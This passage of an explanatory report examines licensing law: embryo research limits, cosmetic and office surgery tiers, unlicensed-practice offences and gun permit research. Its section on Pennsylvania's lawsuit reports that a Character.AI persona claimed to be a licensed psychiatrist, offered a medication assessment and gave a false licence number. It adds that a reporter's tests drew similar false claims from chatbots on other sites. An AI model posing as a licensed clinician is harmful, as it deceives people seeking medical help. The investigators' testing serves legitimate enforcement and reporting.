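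Supporters of an extension to 28 days want to study the third and fourth weeks, when the organs begin to form and some heart and spinal defects arise. Scientists know little about this period because they can rarely obtain embryos of that age. From about four weeks they can use tissue that women donate after an abortion, so the extension would close most of the gap.

Opponents reply that a limit is worthless if legislators move it as soon as it stops anyone. By 28 days the embryo has a beating heart tube and the beginnings of a brain, which cannot yet support feeling. The objection is strongest against supporters who once presented 14 days as a firm moral boundary, and weaker against those who always saw the limit as a compromise, since voters can renegotiate a compromise when the benefits change. Even so, anyone proposing 28 days should explain what would stop a later move to 40.

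New techniques have also made it unclear what the legal definition of an embryo covers. The 1990 Act originally referred to an embryo "where fertilisation is complete", but scientists can create a cloned embryo without fertilisation. A pro-life campaigner argued that the Act therefore did not cover cloning, and the High Court agreed in 2001. Parliament quickly banned placing cloned embryos in women. In 2003 the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the Act had always covered cloned embryos, because Parliament had meant to regulate live human embryos however scientists made them. The US Supreme Court read the statute in the bump-stock case more narrowly.

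Embryo models, which scientists grow from stem cells, are a harder case. Some now closely resemble an embryo of about 14 days. It is unclear whether the Act covers them, and a limit in days makes little sense when there was no fertilisation to count from and the model may skip the early stages. Under a voluntary British code from 2024, an expert committee sets a limit for each experiment.

### What puts a procedure in a stricter tier

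These schemes all grade acts, but they give different weight to invasiveness, reversibility, complications and ethics.

| Scheme | What mainly decides the tier | Example of a stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ontario | Invasiveness, and harm from relying on bad advice | Only authorised people may cut below the dermis |
| England, proposed | Invasiveness, part of the body, likely complications | Body fillers count as surgery |
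| Scotland | Depth, part of the body, anaesthetic, purpose | Microneedling to 1.5 millimetres needs permitted premises |
| Embryology | Ethical concern | No licence can allow research after 14 days |

England would restrict permanent facial fillers more tightly than ordinary ones because they are harder to reverse. If something goes wrong, a doctor can dissolve an ordinary filler but may have to cut out a permanent one. A patient who dislikes the result of Botox can wait a few months for it to wear off.

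Regulators rarely have measured complication rates on which to base risk tiers. England has no central record of cosmetic procedures. The parliamentary committee considered creating one in September 2026, and the patient-safety group Save Face supported the idea but warned that it would be difficult in such a fragmented industry.

Good records would still take time to prove that a procedure was safe. If *n* patients have a treatment and none suffers a particular complication, the true rate could plausibly be as high as

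*3 / n*

using the usual 95% confidence level. A practitioner with 300 successful treatments can therefore rule out only a rate above about 1%. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, researchers would need 30,000 treatments without a single case. New procedures don't come with such records, so regulators use depth and location as rough guides to danger.

If surgeons made a deep chemical peel much safer, regulators would have a good reason to move it to a less restrictive tier. Ethical limits are different, because better laboratory technique would not answer someone who objects to using embryos at all. For this reason Britain leaves the 14-day limit on embryo research to Parliament, while experts at the HFEA decide which projects to license within it.

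### When surgery moves to the doctor's office

An operation's tier can also depend on where it happens. Many American surgeons operate in their own offices, without a hospital's checks. Several states grade office surgery mainly by how deeply the patient is sedated. Florida's Level I covers minor operations under local anaesthetic with little or no sedation. Level II covers moderate sedation, in which the patient can still respond to speech or touch. Level III covers deep sedation and general anaesthesia, under which the patient may need help breathing.

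A facelift could fall into Level II or Level III even if the surgeon makes the same cuts. If a patient stops breathing in a hospital, an emergency team can arrive within minutes. An office may have only the people already in the room, so at Level III Florida requires a trained anaesthesia provider other than the surgeon. It also limits these operations to fairly healthy patients.

The boundaries between the levels are not sharp, because the same dose affects people differently. The American Society of Anesthesiologists therefore advises staff who intend moderate sedation to be ready to rescue a patient who slips into deep sedation. A regulator could sensibly apply this principle more widely and grade acts by their foreseeable outcomes as well as the practitioner's intent.

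The evidence on office surgery is disputed. In August 2000, after several deaths, Florida suspended Level III surgery in offices for 90 days. Hector Vila and colleagues (2003) then compared incident reports from the state's offices and outpatient surgery centres. They estimated 9.2 deaths per 100,000 procedures in offices, nearly twelve times the 0.78 in the centres. But offices did not have to report how many operations they performed, so the rates depended on an estimate. Venkat and colleagues (2004) reanalysed Florida's data with different estimates and found lower rates in offices. A regulator grading settings by risk therefore needs to count all operations as well as deaths.

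Better evidence can also justify moving a procedure to a less strict tier. Women in England once had to take both drugs for an early medical abortion at a hospital or clinic. In 2020, during the pandemic, the government let them take both at home after a remote consultation. Abigail Aiken and colleagues (2021) compared more than 52,000 abortions before and after the change and found that serious complications were very rare in both groups. Parliament made home use permanent in the Health and Care Act 2022, which also gave ministers the power to license cosmetic procedures.

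## The offence of practising without a licence

Reserving an act for licence holders protects patients only if the state punishes anyone else who performs it. Lawyers call the offence unlicensed practice. In some places it covers treating patients without a licence, and in others mainly falsely claiming to be qualified. In 2026 Pennsylvania used the offence against a company whose chatbot had claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist.

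### What the state has to prove

An American prosecutor generally has to prove that the defendant practised medicine, or offered to, without a valid licence, but not that the treatment was bad or hurt anyone. Someone who removes moles without a licence commits the offence even if every wound heals.

Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act, quoted in the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), forbids anyone but a medical doctor to practise medicine, to "purport" to practise it, or to "hold forth" as authorised to do so. An unlicensed person who puts "physician" on their door may therefore break the law before seeing a patient. A court can order them to stop without evidence that they injured anyone.

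Like the licence itself, the offence is meant to stop harm before it happens. But it also covers people who cause no harm, so a lot depends on how the law defines medicine and whom it exempts.

### Treatment in America, titles in Britain

American states define medicine broadly. Florida's definition covers diagnosing, treating, operating on or prescribing for any human disease, pain, injury, deformity or other condition. California's list of conditions includes a "blemish". Read literally, these laws could apply to someone who tells a friend that her rash looks like eczema. Prosecutors don't bring such cases, but people who sell herbal remedies or massage have more reason to fear prosecution. In 2002 California therefore let unlicensed practitioners offer many alternative treatments, provided they avoid surgery, prescription drugs and other listed acts, and tell clients in writing that they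 are not licensed.

Britain's Medical Act 1983 mainly protects titles. Anyone who "wilfully and falsely" pretends to be a registered doctor or uses a title such as "physician" or "general practitioner" commits an offence punishable by a fine. An unregistered healer who is honest about his status can lawfully diagnose an illness and charge for treating it, but he can't sue a patient who refuses to pay for medical advice. Other laws restrict particular activities, such as prescribing medicines and attending a woman in childbirth.

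Dentistry is the main exception. The Dentists Act 1984 forbids people who are not registered to practise dentistry at all, whatever they call themselves.

Protecting titles deals with deception and leaves adults free to choose an unqualified healer. It works badly when patients know someone is unqualified but underestimate the danger, as may happen with cosmetic fillers. Britain partly covers this gap with ordinary criminal law. In *R v Melin* (2019), a case about Botox injections, the Court of Appeal accepted that a lie about being medically qualified can invalidate a patient's consent, which may make the injection an assault.

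### Who is exempt

Broad definitions need exemptions, and American exemptions resemble Ontario's. Florida exempts emergency medical help, the use of "recognized family remedies" at home, and the practice of a church's religious tenets. States also let medical students treat patients under supervision.

The emergency exemption exists because waiting for a doctor can be more dangerous than help from an amateur. Family care is exempt because it is usually low-risk and the police could hardly supervise it. Legislators include the religious exemption to protect freedom of worship. When prosecutors charge parents who relied on prayer, they usually use child neglect laws.

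General information usually falls outside the offence because it isn't directed at a particular patient. An author can publish a book about treating diabetes, but if she tells one reader to halve his insulin dose, she may be practising medicine. Chatbots make this distinction harder to apply because they can adapt general information to each user's symptoms. About a third of American adults used a chatbot for health information in the past year, according to a 2026 poll cited in TechTarget's *Pennsylvania vs. Character.AI*.

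### Penalties that rise with harm

Injury does affect the sentence. The Florida Statutes' *Unlicensed practice of a health care profession* (2024) sets out three main grades of offence. The maximum terms below come from the state's general sentencing law.

| Conduct | Grade | Minimum penalty | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practising with a licence that lapsed less than 12 months ago | First-degree misdemeanour | 30 days and $500 | 1 year |
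| Practising, or offering to practise, without a valid licence | Third-degree felony | 1 year and $1,000 | 5 years |
| Practising without a valid licence and causing serious bodily injury | Second-degree felony | 1 year and $1,000 | 15 years |

In Florida, practising without a licence carries a minimum of one year in prison. If the offence causes serious injury, the maximum sentence triples but the minimum stays the same. The minimum also applies to people who present themselves as able to practise but have treated nobody, because Florida treats this as an attempt to practise. Qualified people who forgot to renew their licence face a lesser charge, but the offence becomes a felony once the licence has been out of date for a year.

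Florida's health department can also fine an offender between $500 and $5,000 per incident without a trial. The fine may not deter anyone by itself. Suppose an unlicensed injector makes $300 from each client and the department detects one treatment in 100. Her expected fine is then at most $50 per treatment. But once the department has sent her a notice to stop, each further day counts as a separate violation, so another month of work could cost her $150,000.

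Possessing a prohibited weapon can bring a heavier sentence even if nobody is injured. In Britain, an adult caught with an illegal handgun faces up to ten years in prison, with a minimum of five unless the court finds exceptional circumstances. A person can be guilty of the offence without knowing what the object is. In *R v Deyemi* (2007), the Court of Appeal upheld the convictions of two men who said they had mistaken an electric stun gun for a torch.

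Someone who falsely claims to be a doctor in Britain faces only a fine under the Medical Act. One reason the penalty is lighter than for having a gun without a licence is that a gun is dangerous in anyone's hands and can kill several people before the police arrive, whereas a bogus doctor has to persuade patients one at a time. The difference is smaller in practice, because prosecutors can charge a bogus doctor with fraud, which carries up to ten years in prison.

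### How offenders are caught

A patient who is happy with a fake doctor has no reason to report him, and one who bought an illegal treatment may be too embarrassed to do so. Authorities therefore also rely on reports from competitors and employers, and on undercover investigators. In Florida in 2016, police arrested Malachi Love-Robinson, an 18-year-old who had opened a clinic in West Palm Beach, after he examined an undercover officer. He was later sentenced to three and a half years for unlicensed practice and other offences, including theft.

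Pharmacies and insurers detect some impostors by checking doctors' registration before dispensing drugs or paying bills. These checks do little against someone who takes cash and prescribes nothing, and they fail if the impostor has fooled the licensing authority. The GMC registered Zholia Alemi in 1995 based on a forged New Zealand degree, and she worked as a psychiatrist in Britain for about two decades. After a court convicted her of forging a patient's will, a local journalist discovered that she had never qualified. In 2023 a judge sentenced her to seven years in prison for fraud and forgery.

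Florida charges each licensed professional $5 with every new licence or renewal to fund action against unlicensed practice, and its health department asks the professional boards for advice on strategy. Licensed professionals know the trade well and can recognise an impostor quickly. They also gain customers whenever the state closes down an unlicensed rival.

### The dentists and the teeth-whiteners

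North Carolina's dentists showed how a profession can exploit this offence. State law allowed only dentists to remove stains from teeth. When salons and mall kiosks began to offer cheap whitening, dentists complained to the State Board of Dental Examiners. Most of the complaints were about low prices, and few mentioned harm to customers. Practising dentists held six of the board's eight seats, and most of the dentists who served on it in this period had earned substantial fees from whitening.

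From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters ordering teeth-whitening providers and their suppliers to stop. Many of the letters warned that unlicensed dentistry was a crime. The board also wrote to mall owners. The providers left the market, although no court had decided whether teeth whitening was dentistry.

The Federal Trade Commission accused the board of illegally suppressing competition. The board replied that, as a state agency, it was exempt from antitrust law. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the US Supreme Court rejected this defence by six votes to three. It held that a board controlled by people who work in the market it regulates is exempt only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision, be able to veto it, and not work in the same market.

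Justice Alito, dissenting, argued that the board was a state agency and that Congress had never meant antitrust law to apply to state agencies. He also warned that courts would struggle to decide how many practising members a board could have before the profession controlled it. His second objection has some merit, since professionals can influence a board without holding most of its seats.

The Court did not decide whether whitening is safe or whether only dentists should do it. England's High Court had held in 2013, in *General Dental Council v Jamous*, that whitening was dentistry, so a neutral judge can reach the same answer as a self-interested board. The American ruling makes it harder for competitors to enforce a broad definition of a profession on their own, but legislators can still write one at the profession's request.

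### When the practice consists of talking

Much professional work is advice, and the US Constitution protects speech. Courts therefore have to decide when a state can make someone get a licence before giving advice.

Upsolve, a nonprofit, wants to train non-lawyers in New York to give free advice to people facing debt-collection lawsuits and help them fill in the state's simple form for responding. New York treats this as practising law without a licence, which can bring up to four years in jail, according to *Upsolve v. Letitia James*, a page by the Institute for Justice, which represents Upsolve.

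In 2022 a judge temporarily blocked the state from enforcing the rule against Upsolve. The Second Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, overturned that order. It agreed that New York was restricting speech but held that the restriction did not depend on the content of the speech. The rule therefore had to pass only a moderately demanding test, which requires a law to serve an important interest without restricting substantially more speech than necessary.

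Judge Lewis Kaplan applied this test in March 2026 and dismissed the case. According to the long extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026), he reasoned that Upsolve could lawfully publish its entire training guide, including when to raise each defence. It needed licensed lawyers only for advice to a particular person about a particular case, which is the advice people are most likely to rely on. He also held that the state didn't have to prove that Upsolve's own volunteers would give bad advice.

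People rely more on advice about their own case, so his distinction makes sense. But it is less convincing as a way to protect these defendants, many of whom can't get a lawyer. If they don't answer the lawsuit, they usually lose by default. A volunteer who makes occasional mistakes could still leave them better off, and Kaplan dismissed the case before either side had to produce evidence on whether that was so.

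On 30 March 2026, the US Supreme Court declined to review the appeals court's decision (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group’s Free Speech Suit*, 2026). Upsolve has also appealed against Kaplan's dismissal, and that appeal was pending in June, when the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, filed a brief supporting the group. Manhattan Institute's *Amicus Brief*, also supporting Upsolve, describes the main issue as whether the state must produce evidence that the advice harms anyone.

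One day after turning Upsolve away, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), a case about a Colorado law that banned licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor who offers only talk therapy, argued that the law restricted what she could say. Eight of the nine justices agreed. In their view, the state favoured one opinion over another because it let a counsellor support a young client's gay identity but not help a client who wanted to change it. They held that the lower courts had to apply a much stricter test to the law's use against talk therapy, but they did not strike down the whole law.

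Justice Jackson dissented, arguing that states have long decided which treatments licensed professionals may give, and that a harmful treatment doesn't become protected because a therapist delivers it in words. The majority replied that medical opinion changes. When many experts classed homosexuality as a disorder, it said, Jackson's reasoning would have allowed a state to ban counsellors from telling gay clients that nothing was wrong with them.

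The ruling does not give unlicensed people a right to practise. The majority noted that licensing laws have traditionally set the qualifications for a profession and have not dictated its members' opinions, which helps New York. But Upsolve can point out that the majority also relied on an earlier case in which the Court treated a ban on giving expert legal advice to terrorist groups as a restriction based on content. That makes it harder to argue that New York's ban is not based on content.

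Colorado soon agreed not to discipline Chiles while her case continues, and a judge formally ordered this in early June, according to Colorado Politics' *Judge approves injunction for Colorado Springs counselor* (2026). The state also passed a replacement law that bans therapists from imposing a "predetermined outcome" on a young patient, according to The Advocate's *Colorado governor signs law protecting LGBTQ+ kids from conversion therapy. Again*. The ban applies whichever outcome the therapist favours, so courts might apply a less strict test to it. Justice Kagan, who joined the majority, wrote separately that a viewpoint-neutral law on health advice would raise a harder question.

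### "Emilie"

On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies for practising medicine without a licence. The company runs Character.AI, a website and app where people talk to chatbots that have invented personalities. Users have created more than 18 million of these characters. Governor Shapiro's administration called the lawsuit the first action of its kind announced by a governor.

A state investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character named Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired. The chatbot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could judge if medication might help, it said this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It also claimed to be registered in Britain and licensed in Pennsylvania, and gave an invalid Pennsylvania licence number.

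By 17 April, the character had about 45,500 recorded user interactions. That figure doesn't show how many people used the character or how many believed it.

Character.AI declined to discuss the lawsuit, but a spokesperson said that its characters are fictional and created by users, and that every chat carries a disclaimer (Engadget, *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors*). Mondaq's *Pennsylvania Sues Character.ai Over Chatbot That Posed As Licensed Psychiatrist* summarises the argument as saying that nobody can reasonably rely on something labelled as fiction.

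Reliance would matter in a suit for damages, but Pennsylvania's statute doesn't require it. The state has to show only that the company practised medicine or held itself out as authorised to. The disclaimer could still help the company, because context affects what counts as a claim. An actor who says "I'm a doctor" on stage is not holding himself out as one. The licence number is harder to defend this way, because the investigator had asked about a real licence in a real state, and a user who asks that may have stopped treating the conversation as a game.

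Other chatbots have done the same thing. Jaxon White, a reporter for Spotlight PA, tested several popular ones, and characters on five other sites gave him false Pennsylvania licence numbers when he asked for them (White, 2026, *multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*). Where a site offered no suitable character, he created a doctor by writing a description. His test shows that the sites don't block such claims, but a user who has just invented a doctor is unlikely to be fooled by it.

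The case was still pending in June 2026. Mondaq's *Character Flaw* notes that it relies entirely on the ordinary medical practice law. Florida instead used consumer protection law when it sued OpenAI that month, alleging that the company had promoted ChatGPT as able to diagnose illness. Pennsylvania has also set up a task force and an online form for the public to report chatbots that pose as professionals.

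### Laws written for AI clinicians

California and Illinois have passed laws that deal directly with AI, and the two states' laws differ in much the same way as British and American laws on doctors. Since January 2026, California has banned AI systems and their advertising from using titles or phrases that suggest a licensed person is giving the care. Each use counts as a separate violation, and licensing boards can enforce the ban. An older California law requires clinics to tell patients when generative AI wrote a medical message, unless a licensed professional has reviewed it. Neither California law stops a chatbot from discussing symptoms.

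A 2025 Illinois law allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They can use AI for paperwork, but it cannot make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients, and a professional must approve any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. According to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026), seven states had banned such chatbots by November 2026.

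California's rule is easier to enforce, since an inspector can find a false title in a few minutes. It is probably also easier to defend in court, because it targets deception. Illinois's law protects people who know they are talking to a machine but trust it too much. But it has to distinguish therapy from friendly conversation, and *Chiles* confirmed that talk therapy is speech. A company could also relabel its product from "therapist" to "wellness coach" without changing anything else.

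A bill that the New York State Senate passed in May 2026 would stop chatbot operators from escaping liability just by telling users that the chatbot isn't human. The penalty could reach $15,000 a day.

### Who is practising?

A chatbot can't hold a licence, pay a fine or go to prison, so authorities have to hold a person or company responsible. In Emilie's case, that could be the user who created the character and gave it the title of doctor. But the company's model produced the licence number and the offer of an assessment, in reply to questions the creator never saw. Pennsylvania therefore argues that the company practised medicine "through the use of" its system.

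This theory puts responsibility on the party best able to change the product, but it fits less well with the rest of licensing law. Under Pennsylvania's Act, a court that finds unlawful practice must order the offender to stop "unless and until" it obtains a licence. A technology company cannot go to medical school, and the Act has no test that its software could take, so the order would in effect permanently ban the conduct, however good the software became.

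If a doctor reviews each of the software's answers before the patient sees it, she is practising medicine and can lose her licence for a bad decision. This safeguard works only if she has time to check the answers. A doctor who approves 600 answers in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each, so the software is making most of the decisions, though she can still lose her licence for them.

Utah is testing a way to let software renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. In January 2026 it announced an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. The state suspended some of its usual rules for the trial. The system can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, excluding riskier ones such as opioid painkillers, but it cannot start new prescriptions. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, after which the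 system can renew that class by itself. The company bought malpractice insurance for the system.

Renewals are a sensible place to start because a human doctor has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug. But 250 cases are a small test. Even if the reviewing doctors found no serious errors in a class, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3/250, or 1.2%. At that rate, 100,000 renewals would include 1,200 serious errors.

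## What licensing has been shown to achieve and to cost

Comparing gun homicide rates between states can't isolate the effect of a licence, because states also differ in poverty, policing and much else. In 2022 Massachusetts, which requires a permit to buy any gun, had 1.6 gun homicides per 100,000 people, while Mississippi, which requires none, had 18.5 (Siegel, 2024, *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates*). But Utah and Maine, which also had no permit law, had slightly lower rates than Massachusetts. To estimate the effect of a licence, researchers therefore look for places that introduced or dropped one, and compare what happened next with what would probably have happened otherwise.

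### Connecticut and its synthetic twin

Connecticut began requiring a permit for handguns in October 1995. Rudolph, Stuart and colleagues (2015), in *Association between Connecticut's permit-to-purchase handgun law and homicides*, estimated how many homicides there would have been without the law. They used the synthetic control method, which combines data from other states to model what would have happened in Connecticut.

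The researchers start with a pool of states that had no such law, 39 in this case. A computer then gives each state a weight of zero or more. The weights add up to one, and the computer chooses them so that the weighted average of the other states follows Connecticut's homicide rate as closely as possible in the years before 1995. After 1995 the weights stay fixed, and the blend shows roughly how Connecticut would have fared without a permit law. If *Y(t)* is Connecticut's rate in year *t*, *Yⱼ(t)* is the rate in state *j*, and *wⱼ* is that state's weight, then

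*estimated effect in year t = Y(t) − Σ wⱼ · Yⱼ(t)*

Suppose the blend is 70% state A and 30% state B. If A later has 5 gun homicides per 100,000 and B has 3, synthetic Connecticut has 4.4. If the real Connecticut has 3.3, the estimated effect is a 25% fall.

Because this method doesn't produce an ordinary confidence interval, researchers repeat the calculation for each other state in the pool as if it had passed a law in 1995. With 39 other states, the strongest possible result, however large Connecticut's gap, is that it is the largest of 40, which would happen by chance about once in 40 times.

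Rudolph and her co-authors estimated that the law cut gun homicides by 40% over its first ten years. Other homicides did not fall, which supports attributing the drop to the handgun permit requirement, because better policing or a stronger economy would probably have reduced stabbings too.

The gun industry's trade association, the NSSF, objected in *Weak Bloomberg Study Draws Unfounded Conclusions* (2015) that the researchers had picked the years and variables that suited them. The association has an obvious interest in the result, but the choice of years does matter, because Connecticut's gun homicides had peaked in the early 1990s and were already falling when the law began. Daniel Webster, who co-wrote the study, replied in Governing, a magazine for state and local officials, that a rapid fall after a peak is common but that Connecticut's was steeper than expected. His reply depends on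 how well the synthetic state represents Connecticut, and most of the synthetic state was Rhode Island. In a state with 20 gun homicides a year, chance alone can easily change the count by a fifth.

McCourt, Crifasi and colleagues (2020), in *Purchaser licensing, point-of-sale background check laws, and firearm homicide and suicide*, later extended the data to 2017 and estimated a fall of 28%. The effect persisted over the longer period, which answers part of the industry's complaint, but the estimate was almost a third smaller. Several people worked on both studies. Degli Esposti, Wiebe and colleagues (2022), in *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, reviewed 17 studies of gun laws that used this method and found that one academic had co-authored seven. More studies by independent teams would make the findings easier to trust.

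### Missouri drops its permit

Missouri had required handgun buyers to get a permit from the local sheriff since 1921, and legislators repealed the law in August 2007. The repeal is a useful second test because the same coincidence is unlikely to have lowered homicides in Connecticut and raised them in Missouri twelve years later.

Webster, Crifasi and Vernick (2014), in *Effects of the Repeal of Missouri's Handgun Purchaser Licensing Law on Homicides*, used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracted the change in other states' gun homicide rates from the change in Missouri's after the repeal. With data up to 2010, they estimated that the repeal raised gun homicides by 23% (95% confidence interval 17% to 30%).

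Difference-in-differences assumes that gun homicide in Missouri would otherwise have followed the same trend as in the comparison states. But a recession or a new drug might affect violent states more than peaceful ones. *Bracketing in the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design* (2019) addressed this by splitting Missouri's neighbours into two groups, one with less gun homicide than Missouri in the mid-1990s and one with more. Such an event should bias the two comparisons in opposite directions, leaving the true effect between the two estimates. The estimates were increases of 17% and 27%, or 0.9 and 1.3 extra gun homicides per 100,000 people. In a state of about six million, that is roughly 55 to 80 more deaths a year.

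Li, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Examining a Hypothesized Causal Chain for the Effects of the 2007 Repeal*, got a less clear result. They compared Missouri with the eight states most like it in poverty, unemployment, imprisonment, policing and gun laws. The repeal appeared to add 1.55 gun homicides per 100,000 people up to 2019, but only 0.70 up to 2013, with an interval that just included zero. The shorter period is probably the fairer test, because the police killing of Michael Brown in Ferguson in 2014 led to unrest and may have changed how officers worked across the state. The researchers also had only one year of data from before the repeal.

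| Study | Comparison | Change in gun homicide | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudolph and colleagues, Connecticut to 2005 | Synthetic control, 39 states | −40% | None; placebo test |
| McCourt and colleagues, Connecticut to 2017 | Synthetic control | −28% | None; placebo test |
| Webster and colleagues, Missouri to 2010 | Other states | +23% | +17% to +30% |
| *Bracketing in the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design*, Missouri to 2016 | All neighbouring states | +24% | +18% to +31% |
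| Li and colleagues, Missouri to 2013 | Eight similar states | +0.70 per 100,000 | −0.04 to +1.45 |
| Li and colleagues, Missouri to 2019 | Eight similar states | +1.55 per 100,000 | +1.20 to +1.90 |
| McCourt and colleagues, Missouri to 2017 | Synthetic control | +47% | None; placebo test |

The 47% estimate is probably too high. McCourt and her colleagues also found that homicides without guns rose by 18% after the repeal. Ending handgun permits can hardly explain that rise, so something else must have been making Missouri more violent. If it raised gun homicides by the same 18%, the repeal would account for a rise of about 25% (1.473 / 1.181 = 1.25). This correction is crude, but it brings the figure close to the earlier estimates.

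Williams (2021), in *Gun Violence in Black and White*, found the opposite pattern among Black residents of St. Louis and Kansas City. Gun homicides rose by 13.2 per 100,000 and other homicides fell by 3.8, mainly because young people switched weapons. If so, more than a quarter of the extra gun deaths replaced killings by other means, and counting only gun deaths overstates the number of lives lost.

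Missouri also widened its self-defence law in 2007. Webster's team counted only about three more justifiable homicides a year afterwards, less than 1% of the state's gun homicides. But that count excludes killings that the authorities considered unlawful, which a broader right to shoot might also encourage.

Li and colleagues looked for direct evidence that guns had become easier for criminals to get. When police recover a gun, they can trace where and when a dealer first sold it. After the repeal, the share of traced guns recovered within a year of sale rose by 10 percentage points more in Missouri than in the comparison states (interval 8 to 13 points). A short gap between sale and recovery often means that someone bought the gun for a person who could not pass a check. The share of traced guns bought in Missouri also rose up to 2013, but the estimate for the full period was too uncertain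 to show whether it rose. The tracing data considerably strengthen the case for the permit law, because few rival explanations for the increase in homicides would also explain why police were recovering guns sooner after sale.

### Suicide

Permits may also prevent suicides, although that was not their main purpose. McCourt and her co-authors estimated that Connecticut's law reduced gun suicides by between 23% and 41%, and that Missouri's repeal increased them by 24%. *Association of Changes in Missouri Firearm Laws* put the increase among people aged 19 to 24 at 22%. An earlier study found smaller effects of about 15% in each state, but a second method did not reproduce the Missouri result.

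Delaying a gun purchase can save someone's life even if they attempt suicide another way. According to *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws*, nearly 90% of people who attempt suicide with a gun die, far more than with most other methods. But a permit requirement can do little for someone who already owns a gun.

### Why a permit might do more than a background check

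Many states have extended background checks to private sales without requiring a permit. Siegel compared the two policies across 48 states from 1976 to 2022. Permit laws that covered all guns were associated with an 18.3% fall in gun homicide (interval 1.9% to 32.0%). Background checks alone were associated with a 3.7% rise, but the interval ran from a 5.3% fall to a 13.6% rise. The two intervals overlap slightly, so the study gives reason to prefer permits but does not prove that background checks alone have no effect. States that adopted permits also had less gun homicide beforehand, and in about half of them the rate was already moving somewhat differently from elsewhere.

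RAND, an American research organisation, grades the evidence on gun laws as inconclusive, limited, moderate or supportive. The last scheduled edition of its review, published in January (RAND, 2026), covers 207 studies, up from 67 in the first. RAND said it had more confidence than before that permit laws may reduce homicides, but the grade is only "limited", according to Napoletano (2026) in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*. Background checks by dealers and on private sales both get "moderate". The previous edition also found limited evidence that permits reduce mass shootings, according to The Trace (2024), a news site that covers gun violence.

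RAND's grades mostly reflect how much sound research agrees on the direction of an effect, and are a poor guide to its size, so its ranking does not necessarily contradict the claim that permits work and checks don't. Permit laws have large estimated effects, but the synthetic control studies of them cover only two states, Connecticut and Missouri. *Firearm licensing laws*, an entry in the American public health policy guide County Health Rankings, calls much the same research "strong evidence". RAND's caution is easier to defend, because a third state might respond quite differently.

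Some of the disappointing results for background checks may be because people ignored the laws. Degli Esposti and colleagues describe studies that counted checks after states extended them to private sales. The number rose in Delaware and Oregon but not in Washington or Colorado. Opponents in Washington had held an "I will not comply" rally, and many law enforcement officials in Colorado said they would not enforce the law. Deaths in Washington and Colorado would therefore be very weak evidence of what checks can do when people carry them out.

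There are still good reasons to expect more from a permit. The buyer usually has to appear before the police, which may deter someone buying for a friend with a criminal record. State and local files also contain misdemeanours and restraining orders that can be missing from the federal database. Part of a permit's effect could also come from the time the application takes. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin estimated that waiting periods, typically of two to seven days, reduce gun homicides by 17%.

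Michigan stopped requiring a permit for purchases from dealers, who must run a federal check anyway, but kept the requirement for private sales. *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* found no clear change in hospital admissions there, compared with a 36% rise after Missouri's full repeal and a 32% fall in a state that adopted a permit. The data combine assaults and accidents, but the contrast suggests that much of the effect of permits comes from covering private sales, which would otherwise involve no check.

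Permits also reduce purchases by people who would never have hurt anyone. Williams estimated that Missouri's repeal doubled handgun background checks, adding 1,387 per 100,000 residents. If it also added 1.2 gun homicides per 100,000, there was about one extra death for every 1,150 extra checks. Checks don't correspond exactly to sales, but nearly all of these buyers must have been harmless. Supporters and opponents of permits could accept both numbers and still disagree about whether preventing the deaths justifies reducing the purchases.

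### Australia after 1996

Australia's reforms after Port Arthur are the most famous evidence for strict gun laws. Chapman, Alpers and colleagues counted 13 mass shootings in the 18 years before the reforms and none in the next ten and a half (*Australia's 1996 Gun Law Reforms*, 2006). If such shootings happened independently at the old rate, the chance of a gap that long would be about 1 in 2,000. But one shooting can inspire another, which makes clusters and quiet periods more common than this calculation assumes. New Zealand still allowed many of the guns that Australia banned and also went from 1997 to 2019 without a massacre, although its smaller population makes that less surprising. Australia's period without a mass shooting ended in 2018, when a man in Western Australia killed six members of his family and himself.

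The effect on ordinary gun deaths is harder to judge because they were already falling before the reforms. The same paper found that gun suicides fell clearly faster after 1996, while the faster fall in gun homicides could easily have been chance. *Association Between Gun Law Reforms and Intentional Firearm Deaths in Australia* (Chapman, Alpers and Jones, 2016) found that gun deaths fell by 3.0% a year before the reforms and 4.9% a year after them. Over ten years, a rate of 100 would fall to about 74 at the old pace and about 61 at the new one, so roughly two-thirds of the decline would have happened anyway.

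Even the remaining third may not be due to the gun laws. Suicides and homicides without guns had been rising before 1996, then also began to fall, and by more than gun deaths did. The researchers, who supported the reforms, concluded they could not tell whether the laws had caused the change in gun deaths.

Other researchers have disagreed about which deaths fell. Baker and McPhedran (2007), in *Gun Laws and Sudden Death*, projected the earlier trend forward and found fewer gun suicides than expected but no effect on gun homicide. Both authors had ties to shooting organisations. Leigh and Neill (2010), in *Do Gun Buybacks Save Lives?*, compared Australian states and found that gun suicides fell most where owners handed in the most guns. A later study by Bartos and others, which Degli Esposti's team reviewed, compared Australia with a synthetic version built from 28 countries and found nearly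 the opposite, that homicides fell and suicides did not. It counted deaths by every method, so it would not detect a fall in gun deaths if people switched to other means.

None of these studies can show whether any effect came from the stricter licences, the gun bans or the buyback, because Australia introduced all three together.

### Midwives, doctors and nurses

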